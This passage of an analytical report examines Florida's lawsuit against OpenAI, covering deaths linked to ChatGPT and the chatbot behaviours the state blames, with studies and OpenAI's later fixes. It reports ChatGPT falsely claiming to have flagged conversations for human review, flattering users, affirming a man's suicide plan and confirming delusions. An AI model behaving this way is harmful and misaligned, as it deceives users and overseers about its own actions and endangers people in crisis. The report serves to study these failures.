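They also found moments when ChatGPT suggested he could change his mind and told him he would not be weak for staying alive, so it did not push in one direction all night. But these moments were occasional, and ChatGPT presented staying alive as one acceptable choice among others, without trying to persuade him to choose it.

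According to his parents, ChatGPT gave Shamblin the 988 crisis line number once, after about four and a half hours of conversation and within roughly the last ten minutes. They say he sent at least eight farewell messages between 3:54 and 4:11 a.m., and that ChatGPT encouraged him after the first two. After each of the next five, it sent the automatic message about a human taking over, and one of those five replies included the 988 number. It answered the last message with praise and a goodbye. One of the family's lawyers told CNN it was unclear whether Shamblin had called the number, but very unlikely given the timing.

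The automatic messages show that OpenAI's software detected the danger, at least at the end. They also promised that a human would step in, but Shamblin had learned three weeks earlier that this was false. According to the families, ChatGPT told both Shamblin and Enneking that other people would become involved, and nobody did. Florida makes this allegation only about Enneking, although the Shamblin transcript is better evidence for it.

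#### What Florida uses

The state gives Shamblin's age and three of ChatGPT's replies, citing CNN's report but not his parents' lawsuit, which has far more detail. The quotations match the report, but the state presents them as if they came from one short exchange. ChatGPT sent the second reply, which told him that he was not rushing and was "just ready," about two hours before he died.

The state leaves out the 988 number, the suggestions that he might stay alive and the messages about a human taking over. It also omits the weeks in which ChatGPT approved of his silence towards his family. Those weeks may matter as much as his last night, because his relatives were already worried and trying to reach him throughout.

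His parents' complaint also describes other difficulties. In 2023 he told them that he had considered suicide in high school. In December 2024 a doctor prescribed him antidepressants, which he was apparently still taking when he died. His parents assert that such drugs do not work against the kind of harm ChatGPT was causing him, but that passage cites no evidence. He was also worried about work. He had told his family that he was sending out applications, but in his note he admitted that he had not applied for any jobs.

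He wrote that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, and his parents' complaint refers to AI products "like, and including, ChatGPT." OpenAI could reasonably ask how much of that time he spent with other companies' chatbots. But ChatGPT wrote the replies he received on the final night, so OpenAI would find it harder to blame another product for those.

OpenAI told CNN in November 2025 that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to better recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. The update came more than two months after Shamblin died, and OpenAI did not address in its statement how the earlier model had responded to him.

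His parents filed their case in Los Angeles on the same day Karen Enneking filed hers in San Francisco, and it is now part of the same coordinated proceeding. Besides the claim about encouraging suicide, they allege that OpenAI's conduct amounted to manslaughter, which none of the other seven lawsuits in the original petition did. They want damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide or self-harm and to report suicidal thoughts to a user's emergency contacts. These terms are much more specific than those of the order Florida wants.

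### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg's case differs from the other two, in which the main accusation is that ChatGPT went along with a man's wish to die. The state alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's false and frightening beliefs about his mother. He killed her and then himself in 2025.

The state says ChatGPT repeatedly interpreted ordinary events as evidence for his suspicions. When he told ChatGPT that he thought his mother was poisoning him, it told him he was not crazy. It said that a receipt from a Chinese restaurant contained symbols representing her and a demon. When she was annoyed that he had turned off a printer, ChatGPT wrote that her reaction resembled that of someone protecting "a surveillance asset."

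The state's evidence linking ChatGPT to his suicide is weaker and rests on one exchange. He raised the idea of being with ChatGPT in the afterlife, and it replied that it would be with him "to the last breath and beyond." The state does not allege that he told ChatGPT he planned to kill himself or his mother. It cites no source for any of these allegations about him, although it cites one each for Enneking and Shamblin.

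Soelberg had serious problems before these conversations. He was 56, had worked for Netscape, Yahoo and EarthLink, and had been out of work since 2021, according to PhilSTAR Life, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. *ChatGPT Will Watch You Die*, a critical commentary on OpenAI, says that by 2018 he had moved back in with his 83-year-old mother in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, after a divorce. It adds that years of police reports described alcoholism, threats of suicide and public disturbances. This history makes it harder to know what ChatGPT contributed. It also means that a chatbot that confirms suspicions would be particularly dangerous for a user like him.

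OpenAI said that it was "deeply saddened" and had contacted the Greenwich police, and that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals, PhilSTAR Life reported. As with the referrals in the Raine case, the importance of this encouragement depends on how often ChatGPT gave it and what else it said. Repeated advice to see a doctor about his suspicions would weaken the state's account considerably, while a single suggestion among many replies that treated the suspicions as true would hardly affect it.

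Two lawsuits appear to concern these deaths. First County Bank, the executor of Soelberg's mother's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. That case is also in the coordinated proceeding, although the bank opposed coordination. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a later suit over a murder-suicide. It names no one, but the details fit Soelberg's case. The suit alleges that design flaws in GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions about brain implants and assassination plots. According to Benesch, the victim's estate is also suing Microsoft. In the estate's case, OpenAI could not easily use the misuse argument it made against the Raines, because Soelberg's mother was not the one using ChatGPT.

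The families' lawyers sometimes blur the difference between these cases. Their petition uses identical wording for Enneking, Shamblin and Raine, saying each died from harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death." Florida's accounts of those three describe no delusions. Evidence that ChatGPT strengthened Soelberg's false beliefs would therefore prove little about why it answered Shamblin as it did, unless both problems came from the same tendency to agree with the user. Florida argues that they did, but it has to show this for each case.

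### Deaths the state does not describe as suicides

Sam Nelson died in 2025 after taking a combination of drugs. In paragraph 67 the state alleges that ChatGPT had told him the combination was safe and never suggested that it could be deadly. The state also says that in earlier conversations ChatGPT gave him personalised tips for getting high and eventually pushed increasingly dangerous amounts and mixtures. In this passage, which is about ChatGPT's reliability, the state alleges that he relied on bad medical advice. Nothing in the complaint suggests that he meant to die.

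The state calls Nelson a "Texas teen." He was a 19-year-old college student, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, so he was legally an adult. But immediately after discussing his death, the complaint claims that ChatGPT is particularly dangerous for teenagers. PPC Land also describes his parents' lawsuit as "Florida-specific," which conflicts with the state's account that he was from Texas.

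The state relies for Nelson on an article about that lawsuit in the online magazine Futurism. The article appeared on 12 May 2026, less than three weeks before Florida sued. Judge Murphy's coordination order, issued three months before the article, does not include the Nelson case. OpenAI's statement in reply to Florida did not mention Nelson.

Two of the attackers in paragraph 99 also died. Matthew Livelsberger blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The state accuses ChatGPT of helping Livelsberger plan his attack. About Van Rootselaar, it says only that there were "extensive conversations" beforehand, and it quotes none of them. It does not mention either death or allege that ChatGPT encouraged either attacker to die, so the complaint does not support counting them as ChatGPT suicides.

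### The deaths compared

The complaint therefore describes four suicides, including Raine's. The table adds Nelson because readers may see his name alongside theirs. In paragraph 169 the state lists people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect," but leaves out Shamblin and Soelberg, so the model given for those two comes from the private lawsuits.

| Person | Age | Home or place of death | Model | What the state alleges ChatGPT did | Source the state cites |
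|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | California | GPT-4o | Validated his despair and helped him plan his death | His parents' lawsuit |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida (not in the complaint) | GPT-4o | Insulted him, helped him buy a weapon and falsely said it would alert the authorities | His mother's lawsuit |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas (not in the complaint) | GPT-4o, according to his parents | Affirmed his plan up to his last message | CNN's report |
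| Stein-Erik Soelberg (murder-suicide) | 56 | Connecticut (not in the complaint) | GPT-4o, according to a lawsuit that appears to be about him | Confirmed his delusions about his mother | None |
| Sam Nelson (overdose, not pleaded as suicide) | 19 | Texas, according to the state | GPT-4o | Told him that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe | Futurism's article on his parents' lawsuit |

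## Which chatbot behaviours does the state blame, and how do they work?

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking. It makes this case mainly in paragraphs 104 to 114 of its complaint, where it alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users too readily, poses as a caring person and draws out conversations. Paragraph 44 contains a similar allegation about the memory feature. These paragraphs don't mention that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged.

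The evidence in paragraphs 104 to 114 comes mostly from news reports. The two users it describes in detail, Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, developed delusions but survived, so it is better evidence of how ChatGPT behaves than of why anyone died.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is partly a product of training. To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals," such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

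OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

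In paragraph 104, the state loosely calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. The tendency was older than the update, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while." Raine died two weeks before the update, and Brooks's delusion began on 6 May, a week after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI therefore cannot blame the faulty version for what ChatGPT wrote to either of them, and its admission about that version does not extend to those conversations, so Florida cannot use it that way.

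The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations to show how often ChatGPT agrees with users. ChatGPT began a reply with a version of "yes" or "correct" nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong." The newspaper started with 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive and kept those since June 2024 that were mainly in English, according to the method note quoted in aritang's *ChatGPT usage*.

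Counting opening words is a crude measure of sycophancy, because "yes" can be the right answer to a factual question or the start of a reply to a request for help. There were 17,500 such openings in 47,000 conversations, so at least 29,500 conversations contained none. The sample is also unusual. Users had made these chats public by creating links to share them, according to beSpacific, and people may share the conversations they find most striking. The state doesn't mention how the chats were selected or that the newspaper counted only opening words.

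Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who say chatbots harmed them. Every person's logs showed signs of delusion. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained a marker of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The second behaviour is harder to excuse than the first, whose figure overstates the problem somewhat because one of the markers is summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does.

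### The memory feature

Memory can make sycophancy carry over between conversations, because the software gives the model saved details about the user along with each new message. If ChatGPT has agreed that a user is a misunderstood genius, and the saved details describe him that way, the next conversation starts from that premise.

The state says OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory feature on by default and advertised it as making ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat." It alleges that the feature instead reinforced whatever users disclosed and simulated a personal bond. OpenAI expanded the feature in April 2025 so that ChatGPT could draw on far more of a user's earlier chats, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), the Toronto Life article on which the state bases most of its account of Brooks.

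OpenAI wrote in its post on the April update that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. The complaint cites no study comparing users with and without the feature. Memory could also protect people, since a stored record of a user's age and past crises could help a system recognise when an ambiguous message is dangerous. It did not protect Raine, whose parents say ChatGPT had stored his age.

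### Human-like language

ChatGPT learned from text that people wrote, so it readily produces "I" and expressions of feeling. Developers can strengthen or weaken this tendency through training and instructions. In paragraph 106, the state calls this anthropomorphic design "unnecessary" and says it seduces users, especially young ones, into confiding in a machine as if it were a friend.

In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 21.2% of chatbot messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A lonely user who receives such replies has little reason to doubt that the chatbot returns their affection.

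A four-week trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI complicates the state's argument. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report asking 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

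Fang and colleagues conclude that a more human-like chatbot design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice, including the engaging one, ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point dependence scale, and the advantage faded with heavier use.

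Florida cites this trial in paragraph 72 but does not mention that result. The result does not refute paragraph 106, though, because the text version also wrote "I" and expressed sympathy. Nobody in the trial used a chatbot without such language, so the trial cannot show what would happen if OpenAI removed that language.

### Replies that prolong a conversation

ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or an offer to do something more. This is convenient for someone planning a holiday, but it gives an isolated or obsessed person another reason to keep chatting. Milton writes that after praising Brooks's first thoughts about mathematics, ChatGPT asked whether he wanted to write a thesis and name his theory. Its offer to help Raine write to his parents had the same form.

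In paragraph 107 the state alleges that ChatGPT "consistently" does this on purpose, but gives no figures. The study of 19 users by Moore and colleagues offers some indirect support. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. This does not show that the messages kept people talking, since someone already absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to bring up love or consciousness.

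The state uses the MIT trial to argue that heavy use is harmful. It correctly reports that participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less with real people and depended on the chatbot more. But Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the version of ChatGPT and the type of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial shows a correlation between time and loneliness, and lonely people may have talked for longer. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but not for everything else that happened to them during the four weeks.

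The participants as a group became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not say whether ChatGPT caused either change. The state includes the trial in its evidence on teenagers, but the participants' average age was almost 40.

Participants in the trial also used ChatGPT far less than the people who died. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Raine's parents say he spent hours on it each day. The trial did not measure suicidal thoughts, and it cannot show how using ChatGPT for several hours a day affects someone in crisis.

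### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

The state's fullest example is Brooks. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes him as a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Within 36 messages it was comparing his remarks to the work of advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. It then told him that his theory could break modern encryption, and sent him to warn government agencies. When nobody replied, it suggested that a security agency was probably watching him. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and it assured him that he was not.

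He eventually turned to Google's chatbot, Gemini. When he first described the theory, Gemini replied that such a discovery would make him a modern Einstein, Milton reports. About a week later, he opened a new chat and asked about the theory neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini replied that the chance the discovery was real was close to zero. Excessive praise is therefore not unique to OpenAI's chatbot. The second reply also suggests that a chatbot's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded and whether the chat is new.

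The state takes its figures from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's chats. In paragraph 112, it says ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of "their communications" and flattered him in 91%. According to Milton, Adler got those percentages by running OpenAI's own tools on one conversation of just over 200 messages. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the whole exchange ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. The state presents the rates from this sample as if they covered the whole exchange, though the rates may well have been similar in the rest.

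The state also alleges that once Brooks discovered the truth, ChatGPT's "only reply" was that he had been right to challenge it. But in the source the state cites, ChatGPT also apologised, said that it had built a false story and wrote at length about the damage. Those apologies do ChatGPT little credit, because they follow the same pattern of agreeing with whatever Brooks had just come to believe.

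Florida gives Torres, an accountant, a single paragraph based on a New York Times article. The state says ChatGPT persuaded him that he was one of a group of souls sent to wake people from a false world. When he asked whether he could fly if he believed it completely, ChatGPT told him that he could. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* adds that he was 42, lived in New York and had talked with ChatGPT for weeks. It also reports that the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions, a detail the state omits. His case shows that ChatGPT could give a delusional man an answer that might have killed him, but one exchange cannot show how often it did so.

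### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A language model writes each reply by continuing the text it has received, including the conversation so far, up to a length limit. After hundreds of messages, the user and the chatbot have written most of that text. If the chatbot has accepted a premise fifty times, accepting it again is the most likely continuation, and the developer's general instructions compete with more text. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Geng and others that found substantial shifts in models' stated beliefs and behaviour after only ten rounds of discussion.

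OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in longer chats, Nolan reports. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, said chatbots can struggle to notice that a long conversation has become absurd and to correct course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases strengthen each other, reinforcing harmful beliefs and deepening the person's isolation and apparent relationship with the chatbot. Their computer simulations show that such a loop is possible, but not how often it occurs. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* notes that these exchanges lack the pushback a friend or therapist would normally provide.

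Conversation length alone does not fully explain how ChatGPT behaved before the deaths. In Shamblin's last conversation, it gave the crisis line number only near the end, but a safeguard that weakened as the conversation went on would have worked better at the start. His explicit final words seem to have triggered the safeguard, while his earlier clear statements of intent did not.

### Escalation, and ChatGPT's false claims about it

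Escalation requires a system separate from the chatbot's replies, in which software flags a conversation and people review it and decide whom to contact. ChatGPT can write that it has escalated a conversation when it hasn't.

When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review. Adler knew from his four years at OpenAI that ChatGPT could not do this, but he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether that had changed. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed it had not. ChatGPT's false claim to Brooks makes it more likely, but does not prove, that it also invented the reporting procedure it described to Enneking.

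Brooks wrote to OpenAI himself, with little more success. Adler found the support team's replies largely generic, with advice on personalisation settings, although one employee acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards," according to Milton. Adler also argues that OpenAI already had software that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected it to anything that would intervene.

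OpenAI described its rules on escalation in August 2025, the month Enneking died. Moore and colleagues summarise them as human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not then referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. If the same policy applied a few weeks earlier, OpenAI would not have alerted the police to anything Enneking wrote about his own plans, however specific. Uthmeier's complaint that OpenAI never alerted the authorities would then be about a deliberate policy, and ChatGPT would have promised Enneking something that OpenAI had decided not to do.

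### Did OpenAI design ChatGPT to keep people hooked?

The state's broadest claim, in paragraph 114, is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users in conversation "by any means, regardless of truth." The paragraph cites no internal document or witness for this. OpenAI presents the sycophancy of April 2025 as a mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said this happened because it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

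Several facts favour OpenAI. Its published rules for how its models should behave discourage sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days. In the summer of 2025 it released GPT-5, designed to flatter less, and some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o were outraged. If OpenAI had put engagement above everything else, it would have had little reason to provoke them.

Other parts of OpenAI's account also help Florida's case. OpenAI wrote that before releasing a model, it tries it on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and "usage patterns." The process included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the April update was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it. That decision put users' approval ahead of a warning from staff, but it falls well short of a plan to hook people regardless of truth.

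OpenAI's explanation also covers only one update and one trait. OpenAI has not called the memory feature or ChatGPT's friendly manner a mistake, and it built both deliberately. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions OpenAI's earlier effort to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. The state could drop its claim about motive and still argue that OpenAI chose these features and should have foreseen how they would work together.

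The commercial motive is plausible but less direct than the state suggests. The best example in the complaint is Brooks, who bought a subscription after ChatGPT told him he needed one to continue his work. But someone on a flat subscription who talks for ten hours a day pays no more than someone who talks for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. OpenAI gains if heavy users are less likely to cancel, or if it trains on their conversations. Records of what OpenAI measured and rewarded during training would be much better evidence of its purpose than the behaviour of the finished product.

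### What has changed since the deaths

OpenAI began changing how ChatGPT handles distress in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI was testing this by late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages (quoted in Willison, 2025).

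A larger update followed on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with it, and that it cut responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported the share of test responses that met OpenAI's standards:

| Subject of the test conversation | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
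| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |

The score for suicide improved least, partly because it started highest, and it ended lowest. About one in eleven test responses on the subject still failed. The failure rate in everyday use may differ, depending on how the test prompts compare with what people write. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in longer and more difficult conversations, and 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

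The company produced these results using its own definition of a good answer, although outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

Most independent evidence on suicide is about older models. In April 2025, an American university team sent nine models a message in which someone who had just lost a job asked a question that hinted at a suicide plan. Milton reports that four of them answered the question. GPT-4o expressed sympathy but still gave the information. The team also tried a message from a user with an obvious delusion, and GPT-4o challenged the delusion only 45% of the time.

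Moore and colleagues studied real conversations. They found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and looked at how the chatbots responded:

| What the chatbot did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

The last figure represents about seven cases, so even one or two classification errors would change it noticeably. The researchers checked all 69 user messages by hand but relied on a language model to classify the replies. The 19 users had come forward because they believed chatbots had harmed them, so the rate among all users could be far lower. The study does establish that the behaviour described in the families' lawsuits also occurred in other people's conversations. One of the 19 died by suicide while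 messaging a chatbot.

GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats in that study and GPT-5 for 11.8%. Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare the two, but they still found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 conversations. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu in February 2026, so the model that Florida links to most of the deaths was no longer available there when the state sued. By then the company had also released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Neither of these studies tested those models, and the October figures are from before their release.

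In May 2026 OpenAI described another measure, "safety summaries," meant to help ChatGPT recognise a danger that becomes clear only over time. They address a weakness that Raine's last photograph had exposed. OpenAI called recognising such risks "a difficult, long-term challenge" because the signs can be subtle and scattered across otherwise ordinary messages.

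## What is OpenAI said to have known before the deaths?

Most of the safeguards OpenAI has described came after these deaths, so its responsibility for lacking them earlier depends partly on what it knew. Several of Florida's counts also depend on this. FDUTPA penalties depend on whether OpenAI "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. "Should have known" is easier to prove, because the state need only show that a reasonable company would have found out. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* reports the claim that OpenAI knew in its headline and the weaker claim that it should have known in its opening sentence.

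Gross negligence is harder to prove. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges "conscious disregard" of the consequences, which would require the defendants to have been aware of the danger. Yet in paragraph 254 it alleges only that they were aware of the danger "or should have been aware." In California, the Raines' lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, according to TIME.

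Exactly what OpenAI knew also matters. Any developer knows that a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice. It is more serious to know that the safeguards for suicidal users fail in long conversations, and more serious still to know that a particular user is in danger.

### The state's evidence

Florida sets out its evidence mainly in paragraphs 161 to 170. Nothing it quotes there mentions suicide or self-harm.

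| Paragraph | What the state alleges or quotes | Source the state gives |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | A 2023 warning that GPT-4 might give advice on crimes | OpenAI's technical report |
| 162 | Altman's "singular obsession" with beating rivals to human-level AI | Unnamed insiders, in a newspaper |
| 163–164 | An earlier launch for GPT-4o, after one week of safety evaluation | None |
| 165 | Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time | None |
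| 165 | OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the model was safe | Unnamed employee, in a press report |
| 166 | Testing was "squeezed," and employees were "dismayed" | None |
| 167 | OpenAI put new products first | A named former employee, in press reports |
| 168 | AI firms have financial reasons to avoid oversight | An open letter that former employees signed |
| 169 | GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI's post of April 2025 |
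| 170 | Altman's remarks on releasing AI while the stakes are low | A recorded interview |

The 2023 warning is solid evidence because OpenAI wrote it. The company said that GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, might respond to unsafe input with undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes." The state concludes that OpenAI had known for years that ChatGPT was advising people on dangerous acts. But the quoted sentence is about crime, and such a general warning does not show that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to encourage a suicidal user. The state can hardly argue that OpenAI kept the risk secret, because the company published the warning, although few ChatGPT users read technical reports.

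### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was to present its new Gemini model. Florida alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google and evaluated the model for one week when it needed months of testing. The Raines had already alleged in their original lawsuit that Altman moved up the deadline, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In the family's amended complaint, Edelson PC adds that OpenAI had planned to release the model later that year.

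Florida's account closely follows the family's, including the claim that the new date made "proper safety testing impossible." The family's lawyers attribute the one-week figure only to "reports." The two complaints are therefore not independent evidence of what happened.

The employee who described the launch party also said, "We basically failed at the process." Both complaints say that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before each release, later admitted that the testing was "not the best way to do it." William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the company under his own name, and the family's lawyers quote him calling its safety work "rushed and not very solid."

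In a footnote, the state blames the rushed review for the departures of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the long-term control of AI. Sutskever resigned the day after the launch and Leike a few days later, which is consistent with the state's claim. But Leike publicly gave broader reasons, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Neither legal complaint quotes him or Sutskever blaming the GPT-4o tests.

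Together these accounts make it plausible that OpenAI hurried, but they contain little about suicidal users. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, so even with more time it might not have found out how GPT-4o would answer a teenager in crisis after months of conversation. GPT-4o had also been public for almost 11 months when Adam Raine died, so what OpenAI had learned from people using it probably mattered more by then than what it had missed in one week of testing.

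OpenAI's statement on the day Florida sued did not mention the launch. Altman had answered similar criticism in an interview at TED2025 on 11 April 2025. When asked about the safety researchers who had resigned, he said there were "clearly different views about AI safety systems" and pointed to OpenAI's track record.

### What OpenAI later published about long conversations

Florida's complaint doesn't include the best evidence about testing, which comes from the safety results OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Those results also included scores for GPT-4o. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% when each test was a conversation of several messages.

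The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. The scores do not prove that, or that anyone at OpenAI knew of the weakness in 2024. They are still good evidence that OpenAI should have known, because a company that sells a product for conversation could have tested it in conversation. It is less certain how much of the drop came from the length of the conversations, because the longer tests may also have contained harder requests.

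On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that went against its safeguards. This admission is much more specific than anything Florida cites. But OpenAI didn't say when it discovered the problem, only that it had "learned over time," which could mean before Adam died in April, before Zane Shamblin died in July, or later. The Raines accuse OpenAI of concealing the problem, but their lawyers leave open whether the company discovered it before the launch or in the months afterwards.

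### The April 2025 update

It is clearer when OpenAI knew about sycophancy. The company withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update within days and said publicly that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not tested specifically for sycophancy.

In paragraph 169, the state applies OpenAI's admission to GPT-4o in general and lists Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and three others as users of that model. Adam died before the update, so records of OpenAI's earlier discussions of sycophancy would be better evidence in his case.

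The admission matters more for the later deaths. Enneking died in August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI published it. The state does not list Shamblin in paragraph 169, but he would have been a better example than Adam. When he died in late July, OpenAI had already acknowledged that a version of GPT-4o had validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI can answer that it had withdrawn that version. That answer would be more convincing if OpenAI had then checked the restored model for the same fault, but neither complaint says whether it did.

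### The written rules on self-harm

The Raines' lawyers accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on suicide, which is a more serious accusation than Florida makes. They added it in their amended complaint of 22 October 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) covered that day. Jay Edelson told TIME that the change was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The rules are in the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave, so anyone can check most of the accusation.

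The lawyers first cite July 2022 guidelines for ChatGPT's trainers, under which the chatbot was to refuse certain requests with a reply such as "I can't answer that." They describe this as a ban on "any discussion of suicide," but the passage they quote covers only requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." That would probably include Adam's questions about methods, but it does not clearly include a message from a user who says he feels suicidal.

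OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) says that the model should let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. It also says the model "should not change or quit the conversation." The family quotes that phrase accurately, but its lawyers claim that OpenAI told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm "only after" telling it to keep talking. In the published text, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm comes first. It also ranks higher, because it is a rule, which users cannot override, while staying in the conversation is a default. The passage on staying in the conversation also refers back to the ban.

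The second disputed change came on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. The lawyers say OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" and merely asked the model to be careful. Futurism similarly called the new wording "a far cry" from treating these subjects as off limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) did move self-harm under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations," but it kept the 2024 ban there word for word, still as a rule that users cannot override. It also added that the model should always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help, and it gave a list of suicide methods as an example of a forbidden answer.

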